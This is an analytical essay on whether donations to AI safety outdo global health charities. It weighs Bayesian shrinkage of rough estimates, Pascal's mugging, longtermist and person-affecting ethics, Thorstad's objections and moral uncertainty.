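In his simplest example, a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, gets the same result by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. By that rule, the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and the older one would score 4.70. The three perfect reviews raise the new restaurant's score above 3.66, but they are too few to outweigh what people know about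 restaurants in general.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives another reason to expect disappointment even when nobody has exaggerated. Suppose ten charities do the same amount of good and a donor's estimate of each contains a random error. If the donor picks the charity with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be too high by about one and a half times the typical error. Because estimates for AI safety contain larger errors than estimates for bed nets, they will reach the top of a donor's list by luck more often.

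### Combining a prior with a rough estimate

To correct for this, a donor needs a *prior*, meaning a view of how much good such a gift is likely to do before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is an average of the two in which the more precise one gets more weight:

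combined estimate = (prior ÷ *s*² + new estimate ÷ *e*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the prior and *e* is the standard deviation of the error in the new estimate. About two-thirds of the possibilities lie within one standard deviation of the middle. If the prior is centred on 0, the estimate is 10, and *s* and *e* are both 1, the combined estimate is 5. If *e* is 10 instead, the combined estimate falls to about 0.1.

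Charities differ so much that it makes more sense to apply the formula to powers of ten, an extension that Karnofsky mentioned but did not pursue. Let 1 stand for the good a dollar does at one of GiveWell's top charities. A donor thinks a dollar for AI safety probably does about as much, give or take a factor of ten, so the prior is 10^0 with a spread of one. An estimate close to Salamon's then says that the dollar does 10^4.5, or about 32,000, times as much good. The donor thinks it could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, which is a spread of three. The combined exponent is:

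(0 ÷ 1 + 4.5 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 9) = 0.45

Since 10^0.45 is about 2.8, an advantage of 32,000 has shrunk to less than 3.

But 2.8 is the median, and a donor who wants to maximise expected lives saved needs the mean. When the possible values span many powers of ten, the mean can be far above the median, because a few very high values raise it and low ones can't offset them. Here the mean is about 31. The AI gift is still far better in expectation, but by much less than a factor of 32,000.

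Even that conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A prior centred on 1 with a spread of one power of ten has a mean of 14, so the donor favoured AI safety by a wide margin before hearing any evidence. The next table uses the same estimate with different priors.

| Middle of the prior | Spread, in powers of ten | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
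| 0.1 | 1 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.49 |

In the last row, health charities do better on both measures. The donor in that row initially assumed that money for AI safety typically does a hundredth as much good as money for a top health charity, which is not an unreasonable view of an untested field.

Karnofsky admitted that nobody knows the right prior. It could describe other AI charities, all charities, or everything a person has ever tried to do for others. David Barry, commenting on the post, showed how much the choice of prior can change an estimate even in global health. He took a published figure of $100 per life for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that such figures come from the best 5 per cent of charities. The typical charity treating the disease would then save a life for about $260 if costs per life at nearly all such charities fell within a tenfold range,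 and for about $4,500 if the range were 10,000-fold.

Toby Ord also replied in the comments, nine years before he published *The Precipice*. He agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, and said that Giving What We Can, which he had founded, already did so informally. But he thought Karnofsky had confused whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it, and had only shown that some people calculate it badly.

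Amodei thought this reading missed the point. He took Karnofsky to be saying that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that people who write down explicit probabilities and payoffs will usually do worse at maximising it than people who rely on experience and rules of thumb. On Ord's view, a donor who finds an error in a calculation should correct it and carry on, while on Amodei's the donor should perhaps stop relying on the calculation.

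Under this formula, a fundraiser could strengthen the case much more with evidence of what the organisation has achieved that narrows the estimate's spread than by claiming a larger benefit. Raising the claimed benefit tenfold, from 10^4.5 to 10^5.5, lifts the combined median only from 2.8 to 3.5. Reducing the estimate's spread from three powers of ten to one, without changing the claim, lifts it to 178. Karnofsky also gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated arguments, since independent errors tend to cancel. Estimates for AI safety seldom have such support, because so many of them take the probability of catastrophe from the same few sources.

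### Pascal's mugging

Some calculations multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. In the thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. The victim does not believe the threat, but however small the chance that it is real, the stranger can name a number of people large enough to make paying look worthwhile. The thought experiment is named after the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward made it sensible to believe in God.

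Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met relied mainly on the argument that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. For some time he believed that this was his main disagreement with them, although the term for such reasoning, "Pascal's mugging", had come from MIRI itself.

Karnofsky's 2011 post gives a reason to refuse the mugger. Suppose the values of a person's actions are centred on 0 with a spread of 1. The mugger claims a value of *X*, with so little support that the claim's error also has a spread of *X*. The formula then gives a combined value of *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which is close to 1 ÷ *X* for large claims. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of a million about a millionth, so larger promises give less reason to pay.

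Karnofsky distrusted round discounts of 90 or 99 per cent because they do not grow with the size of the claim. If a donor assumes that the mugger is 99.99 per cent likely to be lying, a claim of a million still has a value of 100, which is 100 million times the value that Karnofsky's formula gives it. The break-even test has the same weakness. Whether a factor of 36,000 is a large enough margin depends on how large the error in the estimate could be.

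Ord replied that a bell curve is the wrong prior for the mugger's case, and the result depends on the prior. A bell curve makes an action 1,000 times as valuable as usual so improbable that no evidence could support it. Yet the campaign that eradicated smallpox, for example, was that valuable. With a prior that allows for rare, huge successes, large claims are discounted much less, and the mugger becomes harder to dismiss.

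Most arguments for AI safety do not depend on tiny probabilities, as Pascal's mugging does. Salamon's figures are 7 per cent for the risk and 1 in 1,750 for the effect of a year's budget. Any particular dollar has a tiny chance of making the difference, but only because it is a tiny part of the budget. The same is true of a single vote or a brick in a flood wall. The reasonable question for a donor is whether the whole programme has a fair chance of working. Supporters make a weaker argument when they say that even an infinitesimal chance would be enough.

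### Matthews and Alexander

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, made the objection famous in August 2015, soon after attending the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. He says he came away worried in the opening of his article, which NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reposts. When he asked people there why AI risk should come before global poverty, a common answer was that even a tiny reduction in the risk would help so many future people that it outweighed anything done for the poor. He thought this logic could "defend just about anything", according to an excerpt in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021).

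The number of future people came from Bostrom, who estimated that 10^52 lives of 100 years each might be possible if humanity settles other solar systems and learns to run minds on computers. Bostrom gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right and supposed that someone lowered the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He wrote that this would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs actually give 10^52 × 10^–2 × 10^–20, or 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times more than he claimed. The error doesn't affect his argument, which supports Matthews's suspicion that the numbers mattered little to it.

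Matthews's main complaint was that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the risk by 10^–17 and so save 10^35 lives, or the reduction could have dozens more zeros after the decimal point, in which case the gift would save almost nobody. He thought donors would have to know which was true for the argument to work, and that they could not.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that they could. By his count Matthews's smaller figure was 10^–66, and he invented a story to show how small that is. Just before a researcher switches on a hostile AI, a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have also tied in the presidential election, and the researcher has won the lottery twice running. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities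 for these events and got 10^–65. He argued that Matthews's figure was too small, because it implied that a gift to MIRI was less likely to help than all of this was to happen.

Alexander argued that invented numbers can still be useful if people check that they are remotely believable. His example was an 80,000 Hours estimate that a typical doctor in a rich country adds about 4 years of healthy life to patients each year, while donating a tenth of the doctor's salary could add 300. Even if the estimate for doctors were 50 times too low, the donation would still do more good. Comparing Salamon's figure with the cost of vaccination is the same kind of test.

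Alexander was right about 10^–66, but his reply does not answer the whole objection. With 10^52 lives at stake, any believable chance of helping is enough to justify a gift, so the calculation favours every project that might conceivably reduce the risk of extinction, including very bad ones. It also assumes that a gift either helps or does nothing. If there is a similar chance that the gift makes extinction more likely, the expected harm is about as large as the expected benefit. The donor then has to judge which chance is larger, and the number of lives at stake does not help with that.

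He also said the AI risk movement rarely used the argument and did not depend on it. This matches its researchers' published work better than it matches what Karnofsky and Matthews heard from supporters. Another reply, *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, praised Matthews's earlier writing on effective altruism but objected to his facts and background research. Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk. He said he could not justify this and called it an exception that preserved his sanity.

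Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives does not help a donor choose between AI and engineered pandemics, because extinction from either would prevent the same future. Alexander made the related point that the argument applies just as well to asteroids. The figure can matter when a donor compares preventing extinction with preventing malaria, but the donor first has to decide whether to count people who do not yet exist. Later estimates that did count them have ranged from one life per $100 to 10^72 lives per dollar, depending mainly on whether people can leave the Earth and whether computers can be conscious.

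### Models that compare causes

More elaborate models replace each single guess with a range. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the answer and repeats this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The results show how often one cause beats another and by how much on average.

David Denkenberger, an engineer, and three colleagues used this technique in 2022 to compare AI safety with resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, which people could produce if smoke or ash blocked the sun. In their model, the benefit of preparing these foods depends on how likely a nuclear winter or similar disaster is, how badly mass starvation would damage humanity's long-term future, and how much of that damage preparation would prevent. The benefit of AI safety work depends on the size of the risk and how far extra spending would reduce it.

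One version of the model, based partly on a survey of people who study global catastrophic risks, gave about a 99 per cent chance that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods. After the field had received $100 million, the chance was still about 86 per cent. A version based on one team member's estimates gave 99 and 95 per cent respectively. The result reversed only when the team set three to five of the most important inputs to pessimistic values at the same time.

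Denkenberger and one of his co-authors, Joshua Pearce, had earlier helped to found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit that raises money for this work, so readers have the same reason for caution as when SIAI's staff calculated the value of SIAI. Much of the advantage also exists because hardly anyone had funded resilient foods. The percentages describe only the uncertainty within the model. If the model's basic structure is wrong, for example because survivors of a famine would nearly always rebuild, then 99 per cent is much too high. The team warned that uncertainty about the model greatly reduced its overall confidence.

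In 2023, Rethink Priorities released a broader tool, its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter their own assumptions, and the tool converts the results into healthy life per dollar. For existential risk projects, users must estimate the chances that a project achieves nothing or backfires, which Salamon's calculation left out. Most simulated runs then show no benefit, and a few successes produce nearly all of the average. The ranking depends mostly on the chance of success, how much the user values animals and how far into the future the user counts. Two donors with different assumptions can get opposite rankings, but they can compare their inputs to see where they disagree.

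### What a society should pay

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what a whole country should spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). American agencies value saving one life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of their output when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

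In his baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's national output (GDP) would remove half of that removable risk. He counts only people alive today. The model's best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

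| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the main inputs varied at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and spending would do little to reduce it.

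The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the inputs. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare this benefit with only one year of lost consumption, although people pay for ten years. If all ten years are counted, even the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same equations, so their average probably has the same fault.

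With the other inputs unchanged, the first dollar would be worth spending if the risk were above about 2.5 per cent. The 3 per cent that AI experts gave in 2022 is above that threshold, but the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is below it. At a risk of 1 per cent, the first dollar would be worth spending if spending a year's GDP could remove more than about 82 per cent of the removable risk, instead of half.

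Jones's simpler point does not depend on the faulty step. If a programme could remove a 1 per cent risk of death for everyone, Americans should be willing to pay up to $100,000 each for it, even if they give no weight to future generations. The same reasoning applies to a pandemic or any other danger of that size, as Jones notes for asteroids and climate change. It is therefore a reason to spend money on AI safety, but not a reason to rank it first.

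His assumption about what money can achieve is also a guess, and is far more pessimistic than Salamon's. In his baseline, the first dollars spent save American lives at about $25 million each. Salamon's figure was about 13 cents per life, roughly 200 million times lower. She counted everyone in the world, while he counted only Americans, who would be paying, but this accounts for a factof little more than 20. Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of seven, and nearly all the rest of the gap comes from their assumptions about what a dollar could do.

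## The ethical premises behind the comparison

The value of a donation also depends on whose lives the donor counts. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent future generations from existing. Only some of the claims that AI charities make depend on counting those future lives.

| What the fundraiser claims | Must possible future people count? | What else has to be true |
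|---|---|---|
| AI safety deserves money | No | The risk is fairly high, it threatens people now alive, and money can reduce it |
| AI safety saves more lives per dollar than the best health charities | No, but it helps | Saving a person now alive costs less than about $4,500 |
| AI safety is vastly more important than any health charity | Yes | Humanity would otherwise have a long, good future, and small chances of securing it count in full |
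| AI safety is a better cause than preventing engineered pandemics | No | AI is the greater danger, or the cheaper one to reduce |

### Bostrom's argument from the size of the future

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made an argument many longtermists still use. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10^23 people could live there at once. Each century of delay in settling it would lose roughly that many possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

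Bostrom concluded that people should put safety ahead of speed in developing technology, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reaching them a few decades late loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, 1 per cent of it is 10 million years. Someone who wants the largest total of good lives should therefore accept a delay of 10 million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

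To accept Bostrom's argument, a donor has to believe that future lives would be worth living, that they count for about as much as present ones, and that a world with more good lives in it is better. Many people reject the last of these premises. They want people to be happy, but see no loss if more happy people are never created. Bostrom notes that people who value things besides happiness, such as friendship or noble character, can also reach his conclusion.

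### Counting only people who exist anyway

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. A couple who decide not to have a child have not harmed that child, because the child never exists. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of later generations does not make it worse.

Suppose a donor can pay for a hospital programme that will save 100 people from resistant infections, or for an AI safety project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The AI project saves eight of the eight billion people now alive, on average, so a donor who counts only them should choose the hospital. Now suppose that humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 130 million births a year as at present. If the donor counts those people too, the AI project saves about 130,000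 lives on average and is far better. It is the better choice whenever humanity would otherwise last more than about 700 years.

That reversal assumes that saving the 100 patients does not change the size of later generations. Alexandrie and Eden question this assumption in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, because long-run population depends on how many children people choose to have. If family size stays the same however many people there are, a disaster that kills a tenth of every age group leaves all later generations a tenth smaller. By the same reasoning, saving 100 young patients makes every later generation slightly larger, and the hospital remains about 12 times better than the AI project even when future people count. The effect disappears if population returns to a natural limit, or if the patients are too old to have children, as many victims of resistant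 infections are.

A strict person-affecting view can also weaken the case for medical research that is slow to reach patients. Bostrom points out that actions with large effects on the future change which sperm meets which egg, and so change who is born. On this view, an antibiotic that reaches hospitals in 2100 would therefore benefit hardly anyone who would have existed anyway. Charities that pay for antibiotic treatment today avoid this problem.

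Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, if only living people count, extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) begins with a similar calculation. The average person was 38 and could expect to live to 70.5, so the sudden death of all 7.6 billion people would mean the loss of 247 billion years of life. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 2.47 billion years. At $100 per year of life, a rough benchmark for the best global health charities, that reduction is worth $247 billion. To match those charities, a million dollars spent on reducing the risk would have to lower it by about 1 in 25 million.

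### The case that needs no longtermism

Many advocates now leave future generations out of their appeals. Scott Alexander has argued that talking about future generations is an inefficient way to make people worry about something that may soon kill them and everyone they know. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström takes the danger personally, writing in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and that the race to build superintelligence affects his chances of reaching 65.

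In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley make the case with the method American agencies use to judge safety rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics over the next century with his 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a total risk of 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

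They estimate that a set of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7 per cent a year because the benefit comes later. This puts the benefit at $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The precautions are therefore worth their cost even if future generations are given no weight.

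The figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, though Shulman and Thornley regard it as a low bar. Their calculation also gives little reason to put AI first. Of the $319.6 billion of spending they list, about $300 billion is for biosecurity, while AI safety and nuclear risk get up to $10 billion each. A fundraiser can cite them to show that preventing catastrophes deserves more public money, but not that AI deserves most of it.

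This case depends on the probability much more than Bostrom's does. Suppose a $10 billion programme removes 1 per cent of the AI risk over the decade. Under Shulman and Thornley's method, that reduction is worth about $68 billion using Ord's estimate of 10 per cent a century. It is worth about $3 billion, less than the programme costs, using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100, though that estimate covers only extinction and leaves out disasters with many survivors. A longtermist could still approve the programme at the lower estimate, because a vast future can make up for a probability 20 times lower. A donor who counts only people alive today could not. The date of a catastrophe should also matter to that donor, since most people alive today will have died of other causes by 2100.

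Donors also have reason to demand a lower cost per life saved than governments do. Reducing the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected five million lives worldwide, at about $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would lower the cost to $16,000. That is very good value for the American government, but it is still about three to five times the cost per life saved at GiveWell's top charities.

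*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an EA Forum post, counts only current lives and estimates the cost of saving one at $375 for AI safety, $1,000 for biosecurity and $4,500 for global health. The AI figure assumes that spending $3 billion over 30 years would lower a 10 per cent risk to 9.9 per cent. The biosecurity figure was originally $104,167, but the author cut it about a hundredfold because the source described its estimate as conservative. Adjustments that large mean the ranking of the three causes tells donors little. The author concluded that the three are roughly level, and that giving strong priority to extinction risks may require caring about future people. One commenter guessed that later donations achieve 10 to 100 times less than the field's first billion dollars did. Even a tenfold drop would raise the AI figure to $3,750, close to the cost for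 global health.

Charities that want to halt AI development face a further difficulty if they appeal only to the interests of living people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will die anyway and advanced AI might cure ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their risk of dying each year stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when:

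(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

By Bostrom's calculation, developing AI would raise average life expectancy at any risk below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom does not recommend running such risks. When he allows for safety research, waiting often helps, but the best delay is usually less than ten years. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

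Häggström finds the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent. A campaigner for a long halt could reply that nobody knows whether AI would extend life so much, or that people care about humanity's survival as well as the length of their own lives. The second reply is reasonable, but it brings future generations back into the argument.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count. In *High risk, low reward*, he calculates the value of preventing one catastrophe when others may follow. He starts with a model in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction.

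Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century. The expected future after this century is then worth four centuries, so surviving this one secures five centuries of value, including the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, gains 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 centuries. If the risk is only 2 per cent a century, survival secures 50 centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points. The gain is 0.002 × 50, which is again 0.1 centuries. The gains are equal because a higher risk makes a cut of a tenth larger in percentage points but makes the expected future proportionally shorter.

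The answer changes if the danger soon passes. The table uses Thorstad's results for the same cut in this century's risk, from 20 to 18 per cent.

| What happens to the risk later | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| It stays at 20% for ever | 0.1 |
| It falls to 1% after two centuries | 1.6 |
| It falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 16 |
| It falls to 0.1% after ten centuries | 2.8 |
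| It falls to 0.1% after 50 centuries | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds little explanation of how this would reduce the danger enough. Others expect rich societies to spend more on safety. He replies that new technology causes most of the risk, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards the Earth. He does not address the argument that AI itself will end the danger. A fundraiser who relies on that argument, as Muehlhauser did in 2012, can therefore answer Thorstad, but has to defend the argument.

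Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds that common calculations leave out this background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, assume that $250 billion would reduce biological risk by 1 per cent and that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years with ten billion people. In one version of their calculation, a year of life costs $18–50, below the $100 benchmark for global health. That cost stays the same if the total risk from all causes is 1 per cent a century, but rises to $7,100–20,000 if the total risk is 20 per cent.

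He also objects to treating a lasting reduction in risk as a small one. Bostrom claimed in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, since the Earth could support 10^16 future lives. That assumes a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for the next billion years. Even that chance requires keeping the risk below about two in a million per century. People today can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but probably not in all ten million centuries.

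*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that a constant risk is the wrong model for AI. The danger of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. The author also thinks there is a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something, such as a benign AI or space settlements, will secure humanity's survival.

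Even a modest chance that the risk will fall greatly increases the value of the cut. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 0.1 per cent after two centuries. The cut is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 16, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times its value if the risk never falls. If the chance of a fall is only 0.5 per cent, the cut is worth less than 0.2 centuries. When a reader asked why the chance should not be 0.5 per cent, the author said only that this felt too low.

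Thorstad's objections therefore weaken the claim that preventing extinction is vastly better than treating disease, unless the donor has reason to expect extinction risk to fall. They do much less to weaken the case based on protecting people alive today, because that case doesn't depend on the distant future.

### Tiny chances of vast value

In philosophy, *fanaticism* is a willingness to let tiny chances of vast value dominate a choice, as in Pascal's mugging. A fanatical donor would prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10^16 future lives to saving 9,000 people for certain.

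One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but this has strange results. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 people for certain, or accept a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000. Most people would take the second option, and would probably accept a further 1 per cent cut in the chance of success to save 100,000. After 1,000 such trades, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000 and the number of lives is absurdly large. Avoiding that result means refusing one of the trades, although each looks as good as the first. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory of choice must be reckless about tiny chances, too timid to accept a small extra risk for an enormous gain, or inconsistent in how it ranks the options.

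A threshold would also have to apply to the whole field's chance of success, since any single gift or day's work has only a tiny chance of making the difference. A donor who rejects fanaticism can still give to AI safety if the field's chance is several per cent. If it is one in a billion, the donor has to decide whether vast numbers can make up for such a small chance.

Governments have another reason not to base decisions on such numbers. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming would have to impose extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would remove it from office. They suggest that longtermists use ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, and separately persuade people to pay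 for things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges. Private donors are free to spend their own money this way, so Bostrom's argument is more appropriate in a fundraising appeal than in a government budget.

### The claims of people suffering now

Many of the people who die of resistant infections would have survived in a country with better hospitals. Some philosophers think a donor should compare the claims of individuals instead of adding up small benefits to many people. In the earlier example, each of the 100 patients has a whole life at stake, while the AI project lowers each living person's risk of death by only one in a billion. On this approach, the donor should clearly put the patients first.

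Supporters of AI safety can answer that the project still saves eight lives on average, and that each of those people would lose as much as any patient. Vaccination is similar, since nobody knows which children would have caught the disease. This is a good reason not to ignore people just because nobody can name them, but it does not show that donors owe nothing extra to the poor or to people they have harmed. Someone who made a fortune from an AI company may owe compensation to workers and artists whom the company treated unfairly, and paying a debt normally comes before charity. Thorstad lists such duties among the possible objections to longtermism, but thinks many of these objections are hard to sustain if preventing extinction costs a few cents per life. They are stronger if he is right that such figures are far too low.

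In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. Gebru used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and Torres is a former supporter of longtermism. They trace the movements partly to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements' ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They also argue that the people building it use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for harm. They want developers to build systems for specific tasks, because engineers can test these properly.

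Gebru and three colleagues had made a similar complaint about the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said it ignored harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. In their view, warnings about imaginary powerful minds distract from the people who decide to build and sell these systems.

Critics also fear that concern for enormous numbers of future people can be used to excuse almost any harm to people alive today. Torres often cites a passage in Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, where Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country might matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries produce more innovation. Saving a life costs far less in a poor country, so the passage does not imply that donors should give to rich ones. But it shows that ranking people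 by their effect on the distant future can conflict with treating them as equals.

Defenders of AI safety reply to Gebru and Torres that a claim can be true even if powerful people benefit from it, and that companies would also benefit if everyone thought their products were harmless. They argue that a charity's policy proposals are better evidence of whose interests it serves. A ban on building more powerful systems, which MIRI wants, would cost the leading companies a great deal, while a licence that only they could afford would protect them from competitors. Defenders add that extinction would kill the poor too, who have had hardly any say in whether companies should take the risk.

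Experiments have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. The record of individual donors is mixed. Moskovitz and Tuna have given more to global health than to any other cause, so donors can fund AI safety without abandoning the poor. But when a donor moves money from a clinic to a research institute, the clinic loses that money. Some work addresses both present harm and extinction risk, such as independent inspections of AI companies and laws that make them pay for damage. Donors who find the justice critique persuasive but still fear extinction could start by funding this work.

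In his 2026 paper, Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old or gravely ill have the most to gain from new medicine and the least time to wait for it. This will not persuade anyone who thinks poor patients would never get that medicine, and the history of access to antibiotics gives some grounds for that doubt.

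### Dividing gifts under moral uncertainty

Few donors are certain which of these moral views is right. They could act on the most likely one, but a donor who is 55 per cent sure of a person-affecting view would then ignore future people completely. They could instead weight the benefit under each view by the probability that the view is right. In the earlier example, the hospital saves 100 people, and the AI project saves eight people now, or about 130,000 if future people count. A donor who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that future people count would value the AI project at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 130,000, or about 13,000 lives. The AI project has the higher expected value unless that chance is below about 1 in 1,400.

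This lets the view with the largest numbers determine the result almost regardless of how plausible it is, which is the problem of fanaticism again. It also assumes that a life has the same value on both views, but there is no agreed way to compare value across moral theories.

Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability. In the example, the person-affecting view would have 90 delegates out of 100 and the longtermist view 10. The delegates would bargain, and the minority might accept a tenth of the money or concede some questions in return for winning others. Open Philanthropy adopted a related practice, which Karnofsky called "worldview diversification". It put substantial money behind several moral outlooks, including some that favour global health and others that favour preventing catastrophes.

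Splitting money between fields is easiest to justify for a large funder, because returns diminish. Suppose one funder pays for two whole fields, both with the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours expects, and thinks that doubling spending on the first would do one and a half times as much good as doubling spending on the second. The best division is then 60 per cent to the first and 40 per cent to the second. A donor with $1,000 hardly changes how much the next dollar achieves in either field, so to maximise expected value the donor should give the whole sum to the field where that dollar does more good. The donor can still split the gift to treat each moral view fairly, but by the donor's own estimates this would lower its expected value.

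A donor who wants to split their giving could first set aside anything owed as compensation, then divide the rest between people alive today and the long-term future. AI charities can compete for both shares, though they need different evidence for each. To win the share for people alive today, they have to show that they save lives at least as cheaply as the best health charities do. For the long-term share, they mainly compete with charities that try to prevent engineered pandemics or nuclear war, or to help survivors rebuild.

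## Presenting the comparison to donors

Few AI safety charities rank risks in their appeals to donors. The charities usually warn about AI, mention pandemics or nuclear war in passing, or ask donors to trust an expert's judgement. Donors have to work out for themselves why a gift to AI safety should do more good than a gift to another cause.

### What the appeals leave to the donor

Between December 2009 and August 2011, SIAI ran three fundraising campaigns in which richer supporters promised to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (MIRI, 2009) offered "unusually good philanthropic returns", meaning better odds of a good outcome from AI and lower odds of human extinction. Five sponsors put up $100,000. Donors could choose a research proposal to fund and so check the result later, but most gave to the general fund, and earmarked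 gifts paid for only two papers.

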